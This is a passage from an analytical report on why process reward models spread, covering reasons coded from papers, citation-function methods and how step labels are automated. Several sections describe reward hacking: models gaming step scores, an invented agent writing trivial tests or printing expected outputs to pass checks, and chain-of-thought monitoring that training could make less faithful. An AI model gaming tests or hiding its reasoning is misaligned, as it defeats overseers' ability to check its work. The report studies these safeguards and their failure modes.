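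Their solution was to use a PRM's step scores only when every final answer in the group is wrong. When the group contains both right and wrong answers, only the answer checker sets the rewards. They called the checker's rewards "trustworthy but too sparse" and warned that a PRM is an imperfect learned model that can mislead training if it overrides the checker.

This reverses the argument of Lightman and colleagues, who regarded outcomes as the unreliable proxy. Agrawal's team regards the outcome as reliable and argues that a model learns to game the step scores. Their results support this for the case they studied. When they trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model only on a PRM's combined step scores, it solved 14.2% of the 500 MATH problems, against 39.8% with final answers alone. The PRM's scores rose while correctness barely changed, and the solutions it overrated tended to be long and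 to repeat stock words. The team tracked those scores on problems the model had already failed, where few right answers were likely under any method, so the accuracy figures are the better evidence. A 7-billion-parameter model did almost as well with step scores as with final answers (61.0% against 61.7%).

The two positions are compatible because a mathematics answer key is hard to game, and the safety argument was mainly about tasks without one. For researchers who work on problems with answer keys, though, this result is a reason to use step-level rewards sparingly. Zheng and colleagues also rated ORMs as the most resistant to reward hacking, but their evidence is thin. They show only that step lengths in OpenAI's dataset vary more than whole-solution lengths, which does not show reward hacking.

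Agrawal's team gave accuracy as the benefit of step-level rewards, with average improvements of about 20% for the smaller model and 12% for the larger. These are averages of relative gains. In percentage points, the average gains across the six tests were about 3.0 for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger. The larger model's biggest relative gain, 50%, came from a competition test on which it rose from 6.67% to 10.00%, which is one more problem in thirty.

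Agrawal's team also hoped for "more faithful reasoning", which I coded as trust. By "faithful" they meant logically sound, whereas the DeepMind team had worried about whether the written steps are the ones that produce the answer. To test soundness, Agrawal's team had a second PRM, Math-Shepherd, grade the solutions from 0 to 1. It gave 0.14 to solutions from their method and 0.03 to those from the model trained only on the first PRM's scores. Math-Shepherd's training labels came from final answers, and no person rated the reasoning.

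The paper gives no safety reason for using step-level rewards, but its acknowledgements list support from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety, alongside Apple and US government agencies. Safety concerns could promote research through such funding without being a stated motive, though the acknowledgements do not show what the money was for.

### Rewarding steps for safety

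*MONA* (2025) comes from a different line of work. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and the idea is the one Byrnes discussed in connection with Karnofsky's version of process-based training. Like the reply-by-reply scoring in DeepMind's tampering example, MONA stops an early action from earning credit for later rewards. Each action earns only its immediate reward plus an approval score, which is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects:

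ordinary credit for step t = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T

MONA credit for step t = rₜ + approvalₜ

Suppose an agent first writes the tests for a program and then writes the program, and its final reward is the number of tests passed out of ten. With demanding tests the program passes seven, and with trivial tests it passes all ten. Ordinary training gives the test-writing step a credit of 10 for trivial tests and 7 for demanding ones, so the agent learns to write trivial tests. Under MONA, an overseer reads the tests and might approve the demanding set with an 8 and the trivial set with a 1. The later reward does not flow back, and the agent learns to write demanding tests. (All the numbers are invented.)

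*MONA* argues that an agent trained this way has no reason to learn opaque strategies, because an overseer who cannot see the point of a step will not rate it more highly. The protection is partial, since the agent could still cheat within the program-writing step, for instance by recognising the test inputs and printing the expected outputs. *MONA* accepts reward hacking within a single step, which is easier to address, in exchange for avoiding hacking that unfolds over many steps.

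MONA meets both conditions for the safety code. It identifies behaviour that people cannot oversee and claims that step-by-step approval removes the incentive for it. However, the agent no longer learns plans through the later rewards they bring. In the example, MONA scores seven out of ten, while ordinary training scores ten. If safety concerns drove the uptake of a method, some groups should be willing to accept lower performance to use it.

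*MONA* is weak evidence about why step-level supervision of written reasoning spread. Its steps are actions, and its safety comes from blocking later rewards, which does not require anyone to read a chain of thought. It shows that a safety motive led to research on a related method, but the groups that built PRMs for mathematics may never have shared that motive.

SAFFRON-1, which uses PRMs while a model is answering, is more closely related. The survey by Zheng and colleagues describes it in one sentence, under safety-aware scaling. By their account, it makes fewer compute-heavy calls to the PRM and stores results for reuse, for "robust, efficient inference under adversarial conditions". That suggests two codes, safety and search at answer time, with compute as a practical constraint.

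The codes for SAFFRON-1 are provisional, though, because a survey's description is a poor substitute for the paper. Zheng's team say that Math-Shepherd checks steps with symbolic tools and consistency heuristics, but it has a model finish the solution and compares the answers. They also credit a verifier called ThinkPRM to different authors in two places.

### The reasons side by side

The table below applies the six codes to ten works, including surveys, which show how the field describes its purpose. Ahmadi's paper is included for contrast. It agrees that rewarding intermediate steps gives richer credit assignment, but finds such rewards hard to design, annotate and check at scale, and instead has a language model write reward programs.

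| Work | Reason, in a few words | Codes | Safety or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | Human labels are "quite costly" | Accuracy, cheaper labels, credit assignment, search | None |
| Luo and colleagues, 2024 | Existing labels "prohibitively expensive to scale" | Accuracy, cheaper labels, credit assignment, search | None |
| *Rewarding Progress*, 2024 | "improving credit assignment" | Accuracy, credit assignment, search | None in the abstract |
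| Agrawal and colleagues, 2026 | Final-answer rewards "trustworthy but too sparse" | Accuracy, sparse reward, trust | None |
| Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026 | "practical alternative to expensive reward-model training" | Accuracy, lower cost, trust | None; "aligning" means fitting the task |
| *MONA*, 2025 | "mitigate multistep reward hacking" | Safety | Central |
| SAFFRON-1, as Zheng and colleagues describe it | Robustness "under adversarial conditions" | Safety, search | Central |
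| Zheng and colleagues, 2025 (survey) | "finer credit assignment, richer diagnostics, and improved robustness" | Credit assignment, search, trust | Named, not rated |
| *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning*, 2025 | "correctness of the reasoning chain" | Accuracy, credit assignment, search | Set aside in favour of correctness |
| *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs*, 2024 (on verifiers) | "errors in the reasoning process" | Accuracy, trust | None; "alignment" means solving the task |

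These ten papers were chosen to show the range of reasons, so the tally does not estimate how common each one is. Safety is central in two of them, but both were included because they are about safety. An estimate would need a random sample of the papers that cite either founding paper. If 10 papers in a sample of 200 gave a safety reason, the share would be 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 9%. Two readers would have to code each paper and report their agreement as kappa, preferably without knowing which answer the study's designers expected.

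None of the four papers in the table that train or use PRMs for mathematics gives a safety reason in the parts coded here, and all four put accuracy first or present it as the resulting benefit. In these papers, credit assignment, cheaper labels and search are mostly means to accuracy. Credit assignment and cheaper labels could also serve safety, because an overseer would want to know which step went wrong, and cheap labels could help to monitor a system. A coder should therefore look for the purpose each paper gives for a technique, and not infer a motive from the technique itself.

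The two purposes are hardest to separate in claims about interpretability. Ahmadi's impact statement stresses that the rewards are "readable Python code that practitioners can audit", which sounds like oversight, but the readable part is the reward program, and the paper does not connect this to any harm. Zheng's team praised PRMs for showing where an error lies, and described ProcessBench, a 2024 benchmark, as a test of finding the earliest error in competition-level solutions. A tool that finds the earliest error would be equally useful for checking a powerful system and for building a better PRM. If authors do not say which use they have in mind, a reader can't go beyond the trust code.

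Papers with several reasons are easier to interpret if the coder records whether each reason was only named, argued for or measured. Uesato and colleagues measured theirs, paying for thousands of human readings to find trace errors. Lightman and colleagues argued for theirs in a subsection on alignment but scored only final answers. Zheng and colleagues mostly just named safety as a reason. In their conclusion they expect future work to bring "safer, more interpretable" systems, and they remark in passing that PRMs can make agents safer. Yet they left safety out of the six criteria they used to compare rule-based rewards, ORMs and PRMs, which were resource efficiency, granularity, resistance to hacking, generalisation, interpretability and functionality.

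A single mention like this, with no measurement behind it, is weak evidence of a motive. It takes one sentence to write, and by 2025 authors had reason to expect that readers would welcome it. Birhane and colleagues found that many authors likewise raised societal needs in the introduction and then dropped them. Measurement is stronger evidence because it takes effort and can produce an unwelcome result. But the absence of a measurement does not prove insincerity. Wang's team, for example, had people check 160 steps by hand, but did so to find out how accurate their automatic labels were. They reported no trace error rates for the models they trained, so their results don't show whether the extra correct answers came with sounder reasoning.

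## What can the sentences that cite the founding papers show?

Researchers who take up someone else's method usually cite it, and they often explain why in the same sentence or the next one. In citation-context analysis, an analyst reads the text around each citation and decides what purpose the citation serves, which is called its citation function. For step-level supervision, this could separate authors who built on the founding papers from authors who only mentioned them, and show how many in each group presented the work as a contribution to safety.

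A citation count doesn't show whether the citing papers used the work they cite. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured the resulting error in a related case, the use in science of foundation models, which are large pretrained models that other people adapt to their own tasks. Over a five-year period, treating every citation as a use overestimated adoption by 160%. At that rate, a count of 260 papers would include only about 100 in which researchers had run or adapted a model.

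### Fifty years of sorting references

The field began in 1975, when *Social Studies of Science* published two papers that sorted references by function, one by Moravcsik and Murugesan and one by Chubin and Moitra. Simons (2026) recounts this history in *Scaling In, Not Up?*. Chubin and Moitra used six categories in three groups, which were essential (basic or subsidiary), supplementary (additional information or perfunctory) and negational (rejecting the cited work partly or totally). Moravcsik and Murugesan worried about coders who were "not equipped to understand the technical scientific content" of the papers. The same worry applies here, because a coder who does not know how a PRM differs from an ORM will misread many of the relevant sentences.

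In 2006, Teufel and colleagues adapted the early hand-coding schemes for machine learning, in which a program learns from examples that people have labelled. *Can LLMs Predict Citation Intent?* (Koloveas, Chatzopoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes two datasets of labelled citations that are now widely used. SciCite has about 11,000 citation passages in three classes: background, method and comparison of results. ACL-ARC has about 2,000 in six classes: background, motivation, uses, extends, compares or contrasts, and future work.

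Neither dataset has a separate class for criticism, as Chubin and Moitra's scheme did. That class is worth restoring for step-level supervision, because papers that reject a method add to its citation count as much as papers that adopt it. Four citation functions are enough for this case.

| Function | What it would look like here |
|---|---|
| Background | The authors name a founding paper as part of the history of step-level rewards |
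| Uses | The authors train or test a model on PRM800K, OpenAI's set of human step labels |
| Extends | The authors change the method, for example by replacing the human labellers with a program |
| Criticises | The authors dispute a result, or report that the method fails or costs too much |

A single sentence can serve several of these functions, so coders should be able to assign it more than one. Math-Shepherd, for example, both criticises and extends OpenAI's method when it calls that kind of human annotation "quite costly" and then automates it.

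### How well programs assign functions

Koloveas's team tested twelve open-weight language models, from 1 to 27 billion parameters, on both datasets. Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters did best. The scores below are F1 out of 100 for a compressed version of that model.

| Dataset | No examples in the prompt | Best prompt | After further training on the dataset | Best published result, any method |
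|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciCite (three classes) | 75.3 | 78.3 | 86.5 | 89.5 |
| ACL-ARC (six classes) | 50.0 | 61.0 | 68.5 | 76.5 |

Performance drops sharply with six classes, but a study of uptake needs the finer distinctions. SciCite's "method" class would include both a group that downloaded PRM800K and a group that reworked the whole approach. The models were small and from 2024 or earlier, so these scores are a poor guide to what the best current models can do. Anyone using a newer model should measure its accuracy on their own sample.

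The text itself creates two further difficulties. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Pretrained Language Models for Citation Classification via Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, note that the clue to a citation's function may be several sentences away, but a longer passage includes other citations that interfere with classification. They also warn that programs learn false shortcuts from repeated technical phrases. In this literature, the obvious risk is the word "alignment". A program trained on a few hundred examples could learn to label every sentence containing it as a safety citation, though most authors use it only to mean better mathematics.

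Trišović's team worked on a far larger scale, sorting 1.4 million in-text citations from 522,248 papers into background, uses and extends. "Extends" meant that the citing authors had changed the cited model's weights. Of the several methods the team tried, including giving a language model the full paper, the best was showing GPT-4.1-mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model, three sentences of context and no examples.

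They then checked 100 sentences per category by hand. The model had mislabelled 2.8% of the background sentences as uses and 1.8% as extensions. The team classed a paper as an adopter if any one of its sentences qualified, so even these low error rates add up. If the errors are independent, a paper that cites a model once, only as background, has a 4.6% chance of being wrongly classed as an adopter. A paper that does so ten times has a 38% chance (1 − 0.954¹⁰).

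The team estimated the number of false positives and subtracted them. They calculate that without this correction, labels from frontier language models would have overestimated adoption by 22% and customisation by 124%. The error is larger for customisation because it is rare. Only 0.3% of publications in 2024 customised a foundation model, while about twelve times as many cited one as background or used it unchanged, and any of these could be mislabelled as customisation. If safety citations are rare among papers on step-level rewards, labels will overestimate them for the same reason.

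### Ranking references against each other

All of these tools label a citation's function, which is not the same as its influence. An author may cite a paper as background even after taking the central idea of their own work from it. Arnaout, Sternlicht and colleagues (2025) tried to detect influence directly in *In-depth Research Impact Summarization through Fine-Grained Temporal Citation Analysis*. They counted a citation as "impact-revealing" if the citing authors adopted, built on, corrected or refined the cited work. Their classifier gives a language model one citation at a time.

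Collison, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) argue in *Crystal* that a citation is easier to judge alongside the paper's other references, because some authors describe everything they cite in warm detail, while others rely on two or three sources and list the rest. Their method gives a language model every reference in a paper with its surrounding text, and asks it to rank them all and label each as high, medium or low impact. Models are sensitive to the order of a list, so the method does this three times with the references shuffled and takes the majority label.

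On 1,783 human-labelled citations, Crystal was on average 9.5 percentage points more accurate than Arnaout's classifier across three language models.

| Language model | Arnaout and colleagues, accuracy (%) | Crystal, accuracy (%) | Crystal, share of influential citations found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 66.7 | 78.6 | 63.7 |
| o4-mini | 63.0 | 65.4 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 60.8 | 75.1 | 53.3 |

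A program that always answered "not influential" would be right for 67.1% of the citations in the test. Arnaout's classifier was less accurate than that with all three models. Crystal was less accurate than that with o4-mini, partly because its developers counted references that the model left out of its ranking as errors. Measures that correct for the imbalance between influential and non-influential citations favour Crystal more clearly. With GPT-5.1, 72% of the citations Crystal marked as influential really were, but it missed more than a third of the influential ones.

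Collison's team read the 166 influential citations that all three models had missed and found that many had little surrounding text or appeared in a group with other references. Authors often cite the two founding papers that way, as a pair in one bracket after the words "process supervision", so Crystal would probably underrate some of those citations.

### A protocol for the founding papers

No published study appears to have coded the sentences that cite Uesato's and Lightman's papers, but doing so would be a modest task with five steps.

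1. Collect the papers that cite either founding paper, merge the lists and remove duplicates.
2. Draw a random sample of papers.
3. Extract every passage in which a sampled paper cites either one, taking the citing sentence and the sentences on either side.
4. Code the function and the reason separately, using the four functions above and the six motive codes from the previous section, plus "none given".
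5. Have a second person code a subset without seeing the first person's answers, and report the agreement.

A study should take the citation count and the list directly from Semantic Scholar or OpenAlex, two large public indexes, and record the date. A figure from anywhere else will be out of date. The indexes also have gaps. Collison's team found that about 85% of responses from Semantic Scholar's automated interface lacked reference details for licensing reasons, and they recovered many of the missing details from its website. Trišović's team traced another gap to a bug that lost results when they requested 200 or more papers at once. Papers on step-level rewards are mostly free preprints, so the licensing gap should be smaller here, but a study should still report how many papers it failed to retrieve.

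Papers are a better unit to sample than sentences, because a survey can cite the same work half a dozen times and would otherwise swamp the result. The sample size depends on the expected share p and the margin of error d. For 95% confidence the usual formula is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

If about 10% of citing papers mention safety, measuring that share to within 5 points at 95% confidence takes a sample of about 140 papers (3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025). Measuring it to within 2.5 points takes about 550. The size of the literature hardly affects these numbers, so 140 papers would be enough for 3,000 citing papers or for 30,000.

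Comparing two periods takes more papers. A study would need about 200 from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share from 10% to 20%. Two people could still read that many in a few weeks.

Function and reason need separate codes because they vary independently. A group can train on PRM800K and give accuracy as its only reason, and a safety researcher can discuss the founding papers without using the method. A single label such as "safety citation" would group that discussion with adoption of the method.

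If 50 of the 140 papers go to a second coder and 10% of papers mention safety, the two coders would share only about five safety papers, so one disagreement would change the agreement score a great deal. It would be better to give the second coder every paper that the first marked as safety, mixed in random order with a larger number of others. Two annotators on Arnaout's team reached a kappa of 0.68 on whether a citation was impact-revealing. Agreement on motives will probably be lower, as it was for Birhane's team.

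### Correcting a program's mistakes

A study of thousands of papers would need a program to do the first reading, and its errors have to come out of the result. Two rates describe them. Sensitivity is the share of true safety citations that the program flags, and specificity is the share of all other citations that it correctly leaves alone. The flagged papers are a mixture:

share flagged = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

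Solving for the true share gives

true share = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a program flags 12% of papers as mentioning safety, and hand-checking shows a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The corrected share is 0.07 / 0.75, or about 9%. In a set of 1,000 papers, about 93 would mention safety. The program would catch 75 of them, miss 18 and wrongly flag 45 others, for a total of 120 flags.

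The correction depends on how accurate the two rates are, and for a rare category the specificity matters most. If the 0.95 came from checking 100 papers, the true value could plausibly lie between 0.89 and 0.98. The corrected share would then range from about 1% to about 13%, which is too wide to tell us much. The simplest remedy is to read all 120 flagged papers and discard the false ones. Dividing the 75 that remain by the sensitivity again gives about 93, without relying on the uncertain specificity.

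### Two papers that cite the founders

Real citing passages are messier than this arithmetic suggests, as two papers show. The first is Zheng and colleagues' October 2025 survey of PRMs. The passages below come from a 2026 revision.

| Where the passage appears | What the authors cite the 2023 paper for | Function | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Reward models that judge only final answers | Background | None |
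| Section on data | PRM800K, with "better alignment and more interpretable reasoning outcomes" | Background | Accuracy, trust |
| Section on use | Choosing the best of many solutions by PRM score | Background | Accuracy, search |
| Discussion | The expense of labelling every step by hand | Criticises | Cost, as a drawback |
| Appendix | Human labellers who may fail to follow advanced reasoning | Criticises | See below |

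The introduction cites the 2023 paper as its source for outcome reward models. Lightman and colleagues did train one, but as a comparison for their PRM, which outperformed it, and their abstract recommends process supervision. A coder who saw only the citation in the introduction would classify the best-known argument for step labels as a source for outcome supervision. The later passages make the 2023 paper's position clear, which is a good reason to extract every mention in a paper before assigning a label.

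The word "alignment" appears throughout the survey. Zheng's team write that PRMs are a promising way of "aligning language models with fine-grained reasoning quality". This is an accuracy claim by the substitution test in the previous section, because "improving the reasoning of language models" would mean the same thing.

The appendix is the hardest passage to code. Zheng's team argue there that human annotators will stop being reliable judges once models reason better than they do. They call this a "Superalignment" problem, a term for keeping systems more capable than people under control, and recommend "Scalable Oversight", the use of AI tools to help people check AI work. Both terms come from safety research, but the harm the team describe is a "human ceiling" on performance, where a reward model marks down valid reasoning because the annotators could not follow it.

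The passage arguably meets the first condition for a safety code, since it describes people losing the ability to check a system. It fails the second because it presents human step labels as what breaks down, not as a safeguard. A program that searched for safety vocabulary would still flag it.

The second paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), is openly about safety. Models that reason in words before they act often reveal an intention to misbehave, so an automated monitor can read the reasoning and raise an alarm. About forty researchers from AI companies, universities, non-profit groups and a government institute argue that this is a useful accident of current training and that developers should preserve it. The paper cites both founding papers together, after the words "process supervision", in a list of developments that might make such monitoring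 less effective.

The threat is that training applied directly to a model's written reasoning may make that reasoning a less faithful record of how the model reaches its decisions. Korbak's team then say the same method could also make models reason more safely and allow supervision of tasks whose results are hard to evaluate. They ask for more research on the trade-off, and later suggest that developers might accept slightly less readable reasoning if process supervision "dramatically improved alignment".

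Korbak's team makes this citation as background and gives safety reasons both for and against the method. The team did not adopt the method, so the citation does not fit a yes-or-no question about whether safety explains the uptake. They also use the term more broadly than this report does, to include training a model to reason more briefly or in a certain style.

The three-sentence rule also fails on this passage. The sentence after the citation contains the threat, and the possible benefit comes one sentence later. A coder who saw only the citing sentence and its two neighbours would record that the paper presents process supervision as a danger. Three sentences are a reasonable amount of text for a program that sorts uses from mentions, but a person coding reasons should read the whole paragraph.

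Some people involved in the monitoring paper also worked on the founding papers. Bowen Baker, one of its senior authors, worked on the 2023 paper, and Geoffrey Irving worked on DeepMind's. John Schulman and Ilya Sutskever, two of the monitoring paper's four expert endorsers, are also authors of the 2023 paper. Their involvement is good evidence that the founders still saw a connection with safety, but poor evidence that the safety argument had reached anyone new. A study should therefore record whether the citing and cited papers share authors, and report the results with and without the citing papers that do.

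### Gilbert's objection

In 1977, two years after the first papers in the field, Gilbert argued that references often serve to persuade, and that authors direct them at particular audiences. A reader who does not know the audience and its disputes cannot be sure what a reference is for, but classifying references requires competent readers to agree on their purpose.

Gilbert's example, which Simons reconstructs, was a footnote by Chubin and Moitra themselves. It concerns the difference between references, which a paper gives, and citations, which it receives. Chubin and Moitra wrote that Price had introduced the distinction in 1970 and that Gilbert and Woolgar had "reiterated" it in 1974. Under their scheme, this looks like a perfunctory reference or one that gives additional information.

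Gilbert then asked why they had cited the 1974 paper if it only repeated Price. That paper, which Gilbert had co-written, defines the distinction without crediting Price at that point. The wording "introduced", then "reiterated", could therefore be a veiled rebuke for not crediting Price, and the reference might belong in the negational group. Gilbert did not insist on this reading. The example shows that a plausible reading can move a reference from one end of the scheme to the other, and that it took an insider to find this one.

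The same doubt applies to every sentence about step-level rewards. Birhane's team noted that authors write for their reviewers, and an author who calls PRMs safer may also just be copying a phrase from an earlier paper.

Simons used the footnote to test how a language model handles this kind of ambiguity. In the first stage, GPT-5 was given only the footnote's text and classified it 30 times with Chubin and Moitra's scheme. It chose a supplementary category for the 1974 paper every time, labeling it perfunctory in 19 runs and additional information in 11.

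In the second stage, the model also received the full text of the citing paper and both cited papers, and had to propose five different interpretations per run. Some prompts asked for intermediate steps, such as checking expectations against the cited texts, while others went straight to the interpretations. Some prompts also included a paragraph of examples of what citations can do, in one of two versions. Simons ran each of the six combinations 15 times, for 90 runs and 450 interpretations, and sorted the interpretations by 21 recurring themes.

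The interpretations varied with the examples in the prompt. All eight hypotheses that treated the footnote as help for newcomers came from prompts whose examples mentioned that some references point students to introductory reading. With another set of examples, which mentioned muted criticism and rewritten histories, the share of readings in which Chubin and Moitra play down the 1974 paper rose by about 9 points. Many of the themes stayed the same, and the prompts mostly changed how often each one appeared.

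None of the 450 hypotheses fully reproduced Gilbert's reading, but the model did find the evidence for it. In 41 of the 45 runs with intermediate steps, it reported that the 1974 paper defines the distinction without citing Price there. It usually concluded that Chubin and Moitra were arranging a tidy history, and never that they were scolding anyone. Simons suspects that training for agreeable answers biases such models against readings that involve conflict. If so, a language model will undercount criticism, which authors already tend to disguise.

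The test covers one footnote and one model, so it doesn't show how often prompts change a result. All 30 classifications fell within the supplementary group, so the model was consistent at that level, but Gilbert argues that a consistent answer may still be wrong. For the founding papers, a program asked to identify motives would probably find more safety motives if its prompt gave safety as an example. A study should fix its prompt before drawing the sample, then repeat the coding with a differently worded prompt to see how much the share of safety motives changes.

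### What survives the objection

Gilbert's argument is about what a reference means, but some of the evidence a study of uptake needs does not depend on meaning. A coder can check the methods section, the released code or the training data to see whether a group trained on PRM800K, copied the step-scoring method or replaced the human labellers. In Gilbert's own example, the dispute is over whether the footnote was a rebuke, while everyone can see that Chubin and Moitra set the distinction aside for the time being. So the "uses" and "extends" codes are fairly safe, provided that coders look beyond the citing sentence. Doing so also catches the cases that Trišović's team knew their method would miss, where authors cite a work once in general terms and use it later without citing it again.

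The reason codes can still support a weaker claim about what authors chose to tell their readers. If citing is a form of persuasion, a count of reasons shows which arguments authors expected to persuade. Suppose that 9% of citing papers linked the founding work to safety and 80% linked it to accuracy (invented figures). Most readers would then have met the method as a way to get better scores, but the share of authors motivated by safety could be higher or lower than 9%.

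Comparisons between groups are somewhat stronger, because a habit of phrasing that affects everyone equally won't create a difference between groups. If authors who extend the method mention safety no more often than authors who only cite it as background, the safety argument did not set adopters apart, at least in print. Comparisons over time are riskier, because safety talk may have become more fashionable between 2023 and 2026, and that alone could explain a rising share of citations that mention safety.

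The "criticises" code is the least reliable. Authors soften their objections, and language models appear to soften them further, so the count of critical citations is best treated as a minimum. Where two informed coders still disagree after discussion, as they might over Zheng's appendix, the study should report the share both with and without the disputed papers. Asking the authors is a more direct way to learn the private motives behind any of these sentences.

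## Which parts of the original method did later work keep?

A methods section leaves less room for persuasion than a sentence citing earlier work. Authors have to explain where their step labels came from and what they measured, whatever they write about safety, and a reader can compare those choices with what the safety argument needs. This comparison can also help show whether adopters who wanted accuracy kept the safety benefit, which their motives alone can't establish.

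The safety argument requires that people endorse each step and that the signal for a step not depend on what happens afterwards. A method can meet either requirement without the other. Uesato and colleagues noted that a person who grades a step may defer to its outcome, so human labels can still depend on outcomes. A program that checks each line of a formal proof produces labels that don't depend on the outcome but involve no human judgement.

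Both founding papers have the two features, though not in a pure form. DeepMind's annotators could see the reference solution, and their instructions counted a step as a major mistake if it stated something incorrect or if "it would no longer be possible to reach the correct solution" without undoing it. The second criterion is a judgement about the outcome. OpenAI's labellers could also see the correct answer.

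Both teams said they used people because they could not automate the work. Uesato's team lacked a reliable program for judging intermediate steps, and Lightman and colleagues wrote that there was "no simple way to automate process supervision". In their methods sections, both teams present human labour as a necessity, but in their safety arguments they present human endorsement as the goal. A group that later automated the labels could reasonably think it was solving a problem the two teams had left open.

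### How a program labels a step

Most later work follows Math-Shepherd, in which Wang and colleagues defined the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer". Their program labels a step in four stages.

1. It takes a problem with a known answer and a solution that a model has written, divided into steps.
2. It gives a second model, the completer, the problem and the solution up to the step in question. The completer finishes the solution N times. Researchers call each attempt a rollout.
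3. It compares each final answer with the answer key.
4. It turns the results into a label. The soft label is the share of completions that are right. The hard label is 1 if any completion is right and 0 if none is.

In the earlier face-mask problem, the right answer for two days is 12 masks. If a solution begins with "3 × 2 = 6 masks a day" and the completer finishes it eight times, with six completions reaching 12 and two containing a mistake, the soft label is 6/8 = 0.75 and the hard label is 1.

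Suppose the solution instead begins with "3 + 2 = 5 masks a day". Two of eight completions carry the 5 forward and answer 10, while the other six start again, multiply correctly and reach 12. (The counts are invented.) The soft label is again 0.75 and the hard label is again 1, although an annotator would mark the first opening correct and the second incorrect. The garbled "2 days in a day" step that DeepMind printed would probably score even higher, because it already ends in 12 and the completer only has to copy the number.

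The hard label is especially likely to mark a wrong step as correct. If the completer recovers from a wrong step 20% of the time, at least one of eight completions succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%, and the step gets a 1. The opposite error occurs on difficult problems. If a weak completer succeeds only 10% of the time from a sound step, all eight attempts fail 43% of the time, and the step gets a 0.

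Wang's team trained their PRM on hard labels because these suited a standard training pipeline. To check the labels, they marked 160 steps from GSM8K by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter completer and four completions per step, the hard labels matched these marks 86% of the time. The match got worse with more completions, which the team attributed to false positives. This is consistent with the example above, where the wrong step gets a positive label 59% of the time with four completions and 83% with eight.

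The training labels came from eight completions by a 7-billion-parameter completer, so the 86% does not describe the labels the PRM learned from. Completers also produced much worse labels when their training had left out the questions being tested, so automatic labels are most reliable on problems the completer was trained on.

### Searching for the first error

Running many completions from every step takes a lot of compute, and OmegaPRM reduces it with a binary search. Luo and colleagues start from a solution with a wrong answer and run completions from its midpoint. If any of them reaches the correct answer, the program treats the first half as sound and looks for the error in the second half; otherwise, it looks in the first half. It repeats this until the remaining piece is short enough to count as one step.

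In the illustrated example, the program tests the solution after steps 4, 6 and 7. A quarter of the completions succeed from step 4, half succeed from step 6 and none succeed from step 7, so the program marks step 7 as the first error. With the team's eight completions per test, this takes 24 completions, compared with 56 for testing all seven steps.

The search finds the first mistake only if a successful completion means that the earlier steps are sound. If the first mistake is in step 3 and one of the eight completions from step 4 repairs it, the search moves to the second half and never returns to step 3. It then finds the first point from which this completer could not recover, which may be well after the first mistake.

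Luo's team kept OpenAI's practices of labelling only up to the first error and scoring a solution by the product of its step scores, and adapted OpenAI's preference for convincing wrong solutions. But they dropped the idea that a step should be a unit of thought. They treated any run of consecutive tokens as a valid step and aimed to cut each solution into about 16 pieces, because they hypothesised that a PRM does not need meaningful divisions. A step could therefore stop halfway through an equation, which would make it hard for a person to endorse.

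### Step scores without step labels

A further group of methods has no step labels at all. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, showed how to obtain step scores from a model trained only on whether whole solutions were right. They call the result an implicit PRM. It compares two language models, one trained on outcomes and one reference model without that training:

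score for a step = β × log(probability of the step under the trained model / probability under the reference model)

The constant β, set to 0.05, scales the score. In an invented example, a step scores +0.02 if outcome training has raised its probability from 0.20 to 0.30, and −0.07 if training has lowered it from 0.20 to 0.05. In effect, the step gets credit for resembling steps in successful solutions.

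Yuan's team proved that the running total of these scores lies between the average and the maximum outcome score over the reference model's possible continuations. Soft labels estimate the average by sampling, and hard labels estimate the maximum. In the mask example, where six of eight completions succeed, the average is 0.75 and the maximum is 1. With β set to 1, the implicit value is 0.83. Their method therefore estimates the same thing as Math-Shepherd without sampling completions. Collecting Math-Shepherd's labels took 38.8 times as much computation as training an ORM.

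Yuan's team noted that the definition of process reward changed from the correctness of a step in Lightman's work to the expected outcome in Math-Shepherd. When they added Math-Shepherd's step labels to the training data, their implicit PRM did not improve, as one would expect if the labels contain little information beyond the outcomes they came from.

PRIME uses step-level rewards in reinforcement learning. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), it derives them from outcome labels alone during training and adds them to the reward for the final answer. Later work changed the methods but kept the vocabulary. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists OmegaPRM and a similar system, AlphaMath, as shifting the focus from outcome checking to guiding the reasoning. Yet OmegaPRM's labels come entirely from checking final answers reached from points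 partway through a solution.

Other groups dropped step-level supervision altogether. *Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek showed with R1 that outcome-based rewards were enough to train reasoning, which greatly reduced the need for step-level supervision.

### What a PRM learns from such labels

*SCAN* (2025) points out that a PRM trained on completions only estimates the completer's chance of reaching the right answer. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes a PRM, which judges whether the current step is correct, from a value model, which predicts whether the solution will succeed. By these definitions, training on completions produces a value model, even if it is called a PRM.

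Zhang's team at Alibaba's Qwen group trained 7-billion-parameter PRMs on labels from different sources and gave each two tests. The first was best-of-8 selection, scored by final answers. In the second, ProcessBench, the PRM must identify the first wrong step or indicate that there is none. The F1 score combines the share of flawed solutions in which the PRM finds the first wrong step with the share of error-free solutions that it labels as such.

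| Source of step labels | Training samples | Right final answers, best of 8 (%) | Finding the first error (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |
| A language model acting as judge | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Completions, Qwen's data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Completions, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |

The four sources perform almost equally on final answers, with Qwen's completions slightly ahead, but simple majority voting beat them all at 66.2%. Human labels are clearly the best for finding errors, even with the least data. A team that tested only final answers would have no reason to pay for human labels and would not notice that its model was worse at finding errors.

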